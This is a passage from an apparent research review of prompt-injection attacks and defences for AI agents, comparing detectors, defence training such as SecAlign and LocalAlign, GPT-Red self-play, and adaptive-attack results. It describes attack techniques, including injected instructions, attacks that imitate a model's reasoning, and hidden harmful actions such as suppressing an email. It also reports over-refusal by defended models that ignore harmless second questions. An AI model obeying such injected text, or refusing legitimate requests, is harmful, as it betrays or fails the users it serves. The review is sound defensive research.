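Suppose there are three data sets: office emails, jailbreaks and a mixture. A feature that responds to email headers has a weight of −2.0 with all the data, where a negative weight counts towards "harmless". Its weight is −0.2 without the emails, and −1.9 and −2.1 when each of the other two sets is left out instead. Dividing these by the original weight gives 0.10, 0.95 and 1.05, and the retention is the smallest ratio, 0.10. Another feature responds to orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its weight is 1.5 with all the data and 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6 with one set missing, so its retention is 0.80. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so only the email feature qualifies.

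Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a feature as a shortcut. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. A separate classifier provides stronger evidence that shortcuts were available. Using the same kind of features, it correctly identified which data set a sample came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

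A useful feature can have low retention. If only one data set contains attacks hidden in tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognises those attacks will lose weight when that set is missing. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

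Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, which changed average accuracy on unseen data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One gave small data sets more weight. Another deleted the activation patterns that best identified the data set, which raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The information that identifies a data set seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and better tuning might help more.

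### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives harmless text as much attention as the attacks a detector misses, which research on attacks tends to concentrate on. The benchmark has a main collection of 35,000 prompts and five further sets that test particular weaknesses. Shire and Kim report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most attacks and most of the texts it flags are attacks.

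Their best detector, also built from DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention topics such as security or system prompts. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-alarm rate on these prompts still averaged 22.6%.

Extra training reduced false alarms only on prompts similar to the new training examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks. False alarms on other prompts of the same kind fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but stayed at about 31% on the prompts from public collections. If the researchers had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have appeared fixed.

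The subject of the text also affected the errors. DistilBERT, another small model, caught nearly every attack in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% in text about programming. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in legal text.

Changes in format caused even more false alarms. The DeBERTa detector flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts placed inside a data format that tools commonly use, and 79.6% of harmless prompts surrounded by extra text, as in a retrieved passage. The researchers started with prompts that already caused many false alarms, so these rates don't apply to ordinary web pages. But a search agent receives nearly everything in a similar wrapper, and a detector trained on bare prompts may react to the wrapper itself.

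When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. With 999 harmless prompts for every attack, only 7.0% of the DeBERTa detector's alarms would be real. If a search agent read ten harmless results per search, each with an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, the detector would wrongly block at least one result in about 11% of searches.

### Ready-made detectors on other researchers' tests

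Three of these studies tested ProtectAI's detector without changing it. It caught 85.8% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench, 78.9% of the injections inside Akhi's documents, and 8.0% of the injections hidden in emails, tool outputs and similar material in Fomin's collection. Fomin had to convert whole conversations into plain text for the detector, which may have hurt its performance. Even so, nobody could have predicted the 8.0% from the other two results.

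Detectors built to screen chats for harmful content have a further disadvantage, because an injection needn't look harmful. In INFUSE, the benchmark of command-line tasks described earlier, one injection is an instruction to lower the version number in a project file, which would be an ordinary request in a chat.

Nguyen and colleagues placed two such detectors, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, between the agent and the material it read. When a detector flagged a file or a program's output, the software replaced it with a placeholder. They used a subset of tasks on which attacks often worked, and 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Llama Guard lowered the rate to 44.0% and Qwen Guard to 43.8%. Repeatedly telling the agent in a prompt to ignore instructions in files and outputs lowered it to 14.3%.

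The comparison is rough because some defences ran on only part of the subset. The researchers also gave the detectors a yes-or-no question they had written themselves, which may not suit models trained to answer in another format. But Fomin's results support the same conclusion, with Llama Guard catching 97.4% of harmful requests and only 27.4% of the injections hidden in other material.

### A detector that transferred well

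The best contrary result comes from *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from SkillJect. Its detector uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on one piece of text when processing another. It measures the attention between incoming text and the instruction that should govern the task, such as the user's request. It then classifies the text by whether it contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that supports it, or no instruction.

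Jia and colleagues trained the detector on examples that GPT-4o wrote in eight subject areas. They then tested it on *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark by other researchers in which instructions from different sources either agree or conflict. On cases involving tools, the better of two versions had error rates that rounded to 0% with all three language models they tried. On cases where a user's message might conflict with the system prompt, that version missed 4% to 10% of the conflicts, and the simpler version missed 10% to 16%.

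These tool cases are new to the detector but similar to its training data. In training, the hostile instruction was in a tool's response, either after the genuine content or in place of it. In IHEval's tool cases, the conflicting instruction also comes from a tool. The system-prompt cases differ more, because IHEval's system prompts often contain a single rule, such as a ban on commas, while those in training describe an agent and give it several rules. Jia and colleagues suggest that such differences explain the extra errors. If so, the detector did best where the cases were most like its training data, as Fomin's results would lead us to expect.

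On a third benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, the better version missed at most 5% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless texts. The simpler version missed no attacks but raised false alarms on up to 15% of harmless texts, depending on the language model. This test used only 100 sampled examples.

AlignSentinel may still have an advantage on unfamiliar data sets. A detector that sees only the suspicious text can learn the style of the attacks in its training data. AlignSentinel compares the text with what the user asked for, and that relationship may change less from one data set to another. Fomin mentions AlignSentinel but did not test it. Training it repeatedly on many data sets, each time leaving out a different one for testing, would show how much the comparison helps.

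*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) also reports good transfer, under narrower conditions. The researchers set a detector's threshold on Enron emails and then tested it on other collections, including Wikipedia. It caught every injection and flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of the harmless texts. But the researchers shortened every text to 100 words, far less than most web pages, and they acknowledge that other lengths need a different threshold.

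### Detector scores and the model's own resistance

A missed attack is not necessarily a successful one. Shire and Kim count an attack as a success once it gets past the detector, whether or not any language model would obey it. The risk to a user depends on both stages. If the detector blocks a share $d$ of attacks, and the model falls for a share $a$ of those that get through, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}} = (1-d) \times a$$

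Suppose a detector blocks 95% of familiar attacks but only 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the attacks that get through succeed against the model, the overall success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. If 50% succeed, it rises from 2.5% to 20%. The 2% and 50% are values of $a$, which must be measured on attacks that passed the detector, since these may be more or less persuasive than the rest.

The formula also means that a low attack success rate for a product with a built-in detector reflects the model and detector together. The model might still be unsafe without the detector, and the detector might not protect a weaker model.

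Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, which showed that Llama's activations contained enough information to distinguish them from harmless text. But Llama might not use that information to refuse, since the tests in *BrowseSafe++* showed that a model can recognise an injection and still follow it.

None of these detectors addresses evidence manipulation. Their malicious training examples are instructions, jailbreaks and harmful requests. A fake test report praising the Norvane 2 contains none of these, so AlignSentinel should place it in the "no instruction" class, along with genuine reviews. A detector could catch every injection in every new data set and still miss the false evidence that worked best in SearchGEO.

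## Defences tested on new attacks and domains

A developer can also train the language model to ignore malicious text, instead of putting a detector in front of it. OpenAI's first instruction-hierarchy training gave some protection against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training. Later projects used stronger training methods and more varied tests, so they show more clearly what models learn from this training and where it stops helping.

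### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (2024) introduced a method that later work has built on. A program in front of the model puts the application's instruction in one labelled field and the outside data in another. It marks the fields with reserved tokens and prevents outsiders from inserting those tokens into the data. The model then trains on examples in which some data fields contain an injected instruction, and it learns to answer only the real one. For an input $x$ with the correct response $y_{\text{correct}}$, training minimises

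$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)$$

This teaches the model which response to give but not which one to avoid. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a separate project from SearchGEO, added the response to avoid. In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The correct response is the function, and the response the attacker wants, $y_{\text{target}}$, is an answer about dinosaurs. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the first to the second. Let $r_{\text{correct}}$ and $r_{\text{target}}$ be the factors by which training has multiplied the probability of each response, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss can then be written as

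$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{correct}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

$\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. At the start, both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, if training doubles the probability of the function and halves the probability of the dinosaur answer, the loss falls to 0.22.

SecAlign's first results suggested that its resistance generalised well. The researchers trained the model on two simple kinds of attack and tested it on others, including some optimised by software with full access to the model. The handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the success rates of the optimised ones were mostly under 10%, less than a quarter of those against StruQ.

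*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later tested both methods on other benchmarks and found that they made the model somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A model might resist the attacks in a test because it recognises malicious instructions, or because it has learned some simpler feature that attacks in the training data share. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such features by giving only harmless prompts to StruQ and SecAlign versions of two open models, so that every refusal was a false rejection.

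One such feature is position, since injected instructions in the training data tend to come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The table gives the results, in percent, for questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First answer correct | Second answer correct |
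|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7 | 2.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 29.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

In a further test with five questions per prompt, the StruQ version of Mistral became less likely to answer with each successive question.

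These refusals seem to come from SecAlign's training. In the dinosaur example, the attack is a second question, which SecAlign teaches the model to ignore. But the models seem to have learned to ignore whichever request comes second, when they should ignore requests that the user didn't write. Users who ask two questions at once therefore get only one answer, and the models might be less protected against malicious text that comes first.

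The researchers also tested the models on 113 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. The undefended Llama 3 refused 8 of them, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. On Mistral, StruQ raised the number from 3 to 17, while SecAlign lowered it to zero, so the defences don't consistently increase refusals.

Two ready-made detectors reacted far more strongly. Lakera Guard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words, and the rate for ProtectAI's detector rose from 13.8% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the increases to the trigger words, but their own follow-up test suggests that something else about the prompts also contributed. When they removed the words from the same prompts, Lakera Guard still flagged 47.7% and ProtectAI's detector 23.8%. The words therefore account for about 11 points of Lakera Guard's 49-point rise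 and 30 points of ProtectAI's 40-point rise.

The last test measured accuracy on unfamiliar topics. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam and competition questions fell from 31.6% to 22.4% with SecAlign and to 12.8% with StruQ. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign and to 12.1% with StruQ. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to topics that the defence training did not cover, but they did not compare these with topics that it did cover.

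All but one of these six averages also match the accuracy in the two-question test, so the topic results seem to include questions that the models refused because they came second. On first questions alone, Llama 3 with SecAlign lost 13 points on MMLU but gained 2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The training seems to lower accuracy somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that unfamiliar topics are the reason.

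### Attacks that aim for a plausible wrong answer

Defence training can also leave models vulnerable to attacks unlike those they were trained on. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, argue that SecAlign's training examples are too easy. In one, the model has to say whether a forecast is for sunny weather, and the right answer is "True". The injected instruction asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject such an abrupt change of task without learning to reject an instruction that stays on the subject. Someone attacking a shopping assistant would want it to answer "Product 3" instead of "Product 1", and both look like normal answers.

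LocalAlign starts from a model trained with Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign that places injections at random positions. It prompts this model to write an injected instruction that fits the user's task and data but leads to a different answer, such as "False" in the weather example. It then trains the model to prefer the right answer, giving more weight to examples where the model assigns the wrong answer almost as high a probability as the right one.

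The table shows the ASR, in percent, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure is for the most successful of several handwritten attack styles. Of the seven data sets, only AlpacaFarm resembles the training data.

| Data set | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (familiar) | 89.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining several passages) | 74.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Qasper (questions on long papers) | 83.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 |
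| InjecAgent (tool use) | 81.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Open-Prompt (various text tasks) | 87.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| SEP (separating instructions from data) | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta-SecAlign's transfer gap ranges from slightly below zero on SEP to almost 44 points on Qasper. Someone who tested it only on AlpacaFarm, SEP and Open-Prompt would have concluded that the problem was solved. Its two worst results are on the tasks most like a search agent's, which require finding an answer in long or multiple documents. LocalAlign does much better, but its ASR on HotpotQA still rose to 23.0% when the attacks imitated the markers that separate instructions from data.

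It is less certain that LocalAlign works for the reason Gong and colleagues give. They found that Meta-SecAlign was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when that answer was close to the right one, but the correlation was only −0.22, which explains about 5% of the variation. When they replaced the plausible wrong answers in their method with SecAlign's usual examples, the ASR still fell to 24.0% on HotpotQA and 27.0% on Qasper, so about half of the improvement on these two data sets came from other parts of the method. On InjecAgent, by contrast, the ASR was 21.5% without the plausible wrong answers and zero with them.

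The protection makes the models worse at some ordinary tasks. Llama's score for following detailed instructions fell from 80.3% without a defence to 73.9% with LocalAlign, and Qwen3's score on a hard version of MMLU fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of this loss was already present in Meta-SecAlign, and Gong and colleagues stress that LocalAlign scores at most about 2 points below Meta-SecAlign on ordinary tasks.

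### Defences that pass one benchmark and fail another

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 13 data sets covering question answering, summaries, retrieval and code. Many older benchmarks use arbitrary instructions, such as asking the model to name the world's longest river. Geng and colleagues had a language model write instructions that fit each document and serve a realistic goal, such as adding a phishing link, promoting a product or falsely reporting that the user's subscription has expired. Their "direct attack" inserts this instruction without the usual phrases about ignoring earlier instructions.

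The table compares the results of six of the defences on two older benchmarks, Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) and SEP, with their results under the direct attack. The last column is the average score on the 13 data sets with no attack. All figures are in percent.

| Defence | ASR on OPI | ASR on SEP | Average ASR on 13 data sets | ASR on GovReport | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 72 | 56 | 85 | 74 |
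| PromptGuard (detector) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 85 | 66 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 0 | 27 | 80 | 72 |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| DataFilter (rewrites the text) | 7 | 1 | 37 | 28 | 63 |
| PISanitizer (removes instructions) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 25 | 74 |
| SecAlign++ (trained model) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 58 |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are perfect on both older benchmarks, but PromptGuard gives no protection on GovReport, where the task is to summarise long government reports. Document length is probably part of the reason, since PromptGuard cut the ASR from 50% to 17% on a version of HotpotQA with short passages, but only from 14% to 13% on a version with long documents. Attention Tracker gets its ASRs of zero by blocking nearly everything, including most harmless documents.

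SecAlign++, an improved version of SecAlign, generalises best of the usable defences, but only Attention Tracker scores lower on harmless documents. SecAlign++ also held up better than the others when Geng and colleagues used a program to rewrite the malicious instructions in response to each defence. Its average attack success rate rose to 21%, while PISanitizer's rose to 86%.

The commercial models' results also differ greatly from those in earlier tests. GPT-5 resisted every injection in SafeSearch, but the direct attack in PIArena succeeded against it in 70% of cases on short question-answering passages. For Claude-Sonnet-4.5, the attack success rates were 2.8% in SafeSearch and 31% in PIArena. One likely cause is that PIArena joins the user's instruction and the document into a single text, so the model may give the injected instruction the authority of a user's request rather than that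 of a search result. The two tests also use different attacks, so this may not explain the whole difference.

PIArena also provides some evidence on whether training a model to resist commands helps it resist false evidence. On Natural Questions, SecAlign++ reduced the ASR for direct instructions from 49% with no defence to 5%, but for planted false facts it reduced the ASR only from 81% to 58%. PIGuard didn't change the ASR for false facts. The comparison between instructions and false facts is imperfect because the researchers didn't match the two kinds of text in length or style. Still, the much smaller reduction for false facts is what we would expect if the training mainly taught the model to ignore commands.

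### GPT-Red, an attacker trained alongside its targets

These training methods all use a fixed collection of attacks or a simple recipe for making them. OpenAI instead trains a second model to keep finding new attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the largest published attempt. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

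GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, such as researching a question online, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. The program chooses a place where outside text enters the task. GPT-Red writes text for that place, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response until it settles on a version. The program then checks that a real outsider could have placed such text, inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing to work.

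As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Its early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the attack text as its own earlier reasoning. In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow group of attacks that worked. Training it against many defenders made it search for each one's weaknesses.

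The tasks are also much more varied than in earlier work, including quick searches, long research jobs, email and calendars, software tools, coding, and web pages seen as screenshots. Wallace and colleagues build them by adding an attack to tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models, so the range of attacks can grow as the models train on more kinds of work. *TRACER* gives some reason to expect variety to help, since training a small model on two channels also made it safer on one it had not trained on.

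A smaller controlled experiment provides evidence that self-play itself helps. The researchers trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could revise its attacks, and one trained through self-play. Copies trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests kept out of training. The experiment covered only attacks in the user's or developer's messages, not those in search results.

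### How new the held-out tests were for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and kept several kinds of test out of that training. The table shows what was new in each test of attacks hidden in outside material.

| Test | New to GPT-5.6 | Already familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | The individual attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | Resisted over 50% and up to 89%, across the first three tests |
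| One data set from each domain | The tasks and scenarios | The attacker and the general type of work | As above |
| Coding with tools and files | The whole domain | The attacker | As above |
| Scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, attacked by GPT-Red | The scenarios | The attacker | ASR below 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | The scenarios and the attackers | None of the attacks used in training | ASR of 0%, after correcting one wrong verdict |

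The first three results are worse than the last two, but they come from deliberately hard attacks. For the first test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some test cases also had wrong labels or ambiguous instructions that prevented any model from scoring 100%. If the score requires the model to finish the user's task, as the training reward does, some failures were not successful attacks. The success rate of an ordinary malicious page would probably be much lower than these failure rates.

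However, GPT-Red wrote the attacks in every test except the last. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's weaker attacks, so it may have learned to recognise patterns specific to them as well as malicious instructions in general. Even the coding test is only partly new, because GPT-Red had practised attacking coding agents, although OpenAI kept coding out of GPT-5.6's training against attacks.

People wrote the competition attacks, so these attacks are the best evidence that the resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's style. But they were written in late 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to its weaknesses. The other test in the last two rows did adapt its attacker to the model, but that attacker was a familiar one. A test with new attackers who could study GPT-5.6 would be more demanding than either.

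The most dramatic improvement was against attacks in user or developer messages that imitated the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from a training run that specialised in this technique, which GPT-Red also used. The result therefore shows that OpenAI fixed a serious known weakness, but it is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar kinds of attack. The two models also differ in many ways besides their defence training.

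For search agents, the main limitation is the kind of attack GPT-Red makes. It inserts instructions, and in a search task it can replace only one result, so it can't build several pages that appear to agree. In SearchGEO, such pages worked far better than hidden commands. GPT-5.6 may also have become more sceptical of false evidence, but none of these tests measured that.

### Learning from the model's behaviour without an attack

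Training on more attacks can make a model disregard useful text. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a user has told to change a password, which requires a verification code the agent can retrieve with its tools. The undefended model retrieves the code and changes the password. A model trained to resist injections asks the user for the code instead, apparently because it has learned not to act on anything a tool returns.

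RAISED tries to avoid this by using the undefended model as the teacher. The model first invents tasks, solves them and writes attacks to insert in the tools' outputs. Many of the tasks require it to follow legitimate guidance from a tool. A copy of the model then sees the task with or without the attack, and learns to match the probabilities that the original model gave each next word when there was no attack:

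$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's set of probabilities at position $i$, $h'_i$ is the text in the copy's context so far, possibly including an attack, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Training teaches the copy to behave as if the attack weren't there, and doesn't push it to change its behaviour otherwise.

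RAISED's protection carried over well to benchmarks that other researchers had built. With Gemma-4-12B, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which tests agents on office, banking and travel tasks. It cut the ASR from 53.4% to 1.6% on AgentDyn, where outside text also contains instructions that the agent should follow. SecAlign++ was about as safe as RAISED on both, but when there was no attack it completed only 45.6% of AgentDyn tasks, against 60.0% for RAISED and 61.7% for the undefended model. On a second model, Nemotron, RAISED had a lower ASR than SecAlign++ on all three injection benchmarks.

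SecAlign++'s good results here don't necessarily contradict LocalAlign's finding that Meta-SecAlign, the same improved version of SecAlign, fails on document questions. An injected instruction to make a payment or send an email usually has little to do with the user's task, while an injected wrong answer to the user's question looks much like the right one. The RAISED tests also used only attacks written without knowledge of the defended model, so they don't show how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

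The undefended Gemma's ASR also depended heavily on the benchmark. It was 1.0% on InjecAgent, where the model seemed to need no defence, and over 50% on AgentDyn.

### Practising on a simulated web

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) simulates the web with a language model that predicts the next page from the current page and an agent's action. This lets the researchers invent new websites and attacks without building them. They first trained a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks that a second model kept adjusting so that the agent solved about half of them. Then they added an attacker that earned a reward only when it caused a failure in a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

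The evaluation measured how many of 150 form-filling tasks the agent completed, not how often the attacker succeeded. The completion rate rose from 74.9% to 81.3% without an attack, from 48.1% to 57.5% against attackers used in the training, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in the training.

The improvement therefore carried over to a new attacker, but part of it came from greater skill at the tasks. The first stage of training contained no attacks, but it raised completion against the training attackers to 54.3%, and that rise was about two-thirds of the total gain. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent from this stage against Kimi-K3, so we don't know how much of the gain against Kimi-K3 came from the first stage. After all the training, Kimi-K3 still reduced completion by about 50 percentage points with one injection per task.

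The researchers also tried the agent in a real browser, where its success rate without attacks rose from 25.6% to 44.4% after the first stage. This is evidence only that its skill at filling in forms transfers to real software. They did not test the agent trained against attackers there, so all the evidence for its resistance comes from the simulator. When the simulator adds an attack, it can also remove a button that the task requires, which makes the task impossible for any agent.

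### A guarantee that doesn't depend on past attacks

A defence doesn't need to recognise attacks if it can rely on honest sources outnumbering malicious ones. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to web search. Its program has the language model answer the user's question separately for each search result, using only that result. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The program finds the largest group of results whose answers don't conflict, and picks the group with higher-ranked results if there is a tie. The language model then writes the final answer using only this group.

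Suppose there are five results. The answers from results 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do those from 1, 2 and 5, but result 3 contradicts result 5, and result 4 contradicts all the others. Both groups have three members, so the program keeps results 1, 2 and 3. Whether result 4 contains a hidden command or a false claim, it can affect only its own answer until the program has decided whether to keep it.

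The guarantee applies when the attacker controls at most a fifth of the $k$ results, leaving $m$ honest ones. It also requires the contradiction checker to be accurate enough. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the highest chance that it wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the highest chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. The conditions are

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \quad \text{and} \quad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

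for some small constants $\mu$ (below ½) and $\delta$ (below 1). If they hold and $k$ is large enough, the chance that a malicious result gets into the chosen group shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. With a checker that never makes a mistake, the program keeps exactly the honest results as long as they are a majority.

The condition on $\epsilon_1$ is strict. With 20 results, 4 of them malicious, the checker must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than about 3% of honest pairs. The limit tightens as the number of results grows, but the guarantee holds only when that number is large. Shen and colleagues use a checker that is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures don't measure $\epsilon_1$ directly, but they suggest real systems may not always meet the condition.

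The method also takes more computing. With 20 results, the language model runs 21 times instead of once, and the checker makes 190 comparisons. The program then searches about a million groups, which takes little time, but the number of groups doubles with every extra result. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues use random samples that favour the more reliable results, which preserves only part of the guarantee.

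Product recommendations could break the method's main assumption, because honest reviewers often disagree. Suppose two of ten results, within the limit of one-fifth, are planted pages praising the Norvane 2 air purifier, and the other eight each recommend a different purifier. If the checker treats different recommendations as contradictions, the two planted pages form the largest group that agrees, and the program passes only those two to the model.

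## Tests by attackers who adapt to the model

Most of the defences in the previous section were tested on attacks written in advance. Such tests estimate an average failure rate, but a persistent attacker needs only one version that works. In an adaptive test, the tester keeps revising the attack based on how the model or its defence responds, until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Let $s_j(x)$ be 1 if the malicious text $x$ achieves the attacker's goal in scenario $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ scenarios and $k$ attempts at each, the two kinds of test measure

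$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(x_j) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i \le k}\, s_j(x_{j,i})$$

In the fixed test, $x_j$ is the one text stored for scenario $j$. In the adaptive test, the attacker writes each $x_{j,i}$ after seeing the results of the earlier attempts, and the attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

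In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted general search methods to find attacks against each defence, using a large amount of computing power. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

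| Approach | Defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
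| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences against injection. The table's figures aren't comparable with one another, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's own test and chose whichever attack they expected to work best.

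Some of these attackers had advantages that an outsider would lack. For example, the automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. But some attacks worked without inside knowledge. The attack on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases before the attacker knew how the defence worked, and in 95% afterwards. The people in the competition had only limited feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. On a selected set of scenarios, stored attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together succeeded every time.

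Adaptive attackers vary widely in strength. Geng and colleagues' rewriting program raised the average success rate against Meta-SecAlign (there called SecAlign++) only to 21%, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. The benchmarks differ, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap, but 21% was clearly not an upper limit. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but never that it is secure. A developer can therefore report at most that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

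Training may still help against attackers who adapt. In earlier research on image classifiers, it gave meaningful protection when researchers generated new attacks during training, though only against the range of attacks they used. OpenAI's GPT-Red follows this approach.

### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 leading models that had no separate defence in front of them. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

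The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email that the assistant will read. The participant has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

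Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. The rule that the attack must stay hidden lowers these figures, because it excludes attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. An email wrongly marked as read is a problem even if the agent mentions it.

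Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single attack, which seems too strong a claim. The conditions did favour attackers, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked the developers to turn off their filters. But the rates also include every failed attempt by a beginner and experiments that participants never submitted for judging. An expert with the same information could succeed more often per attempt.

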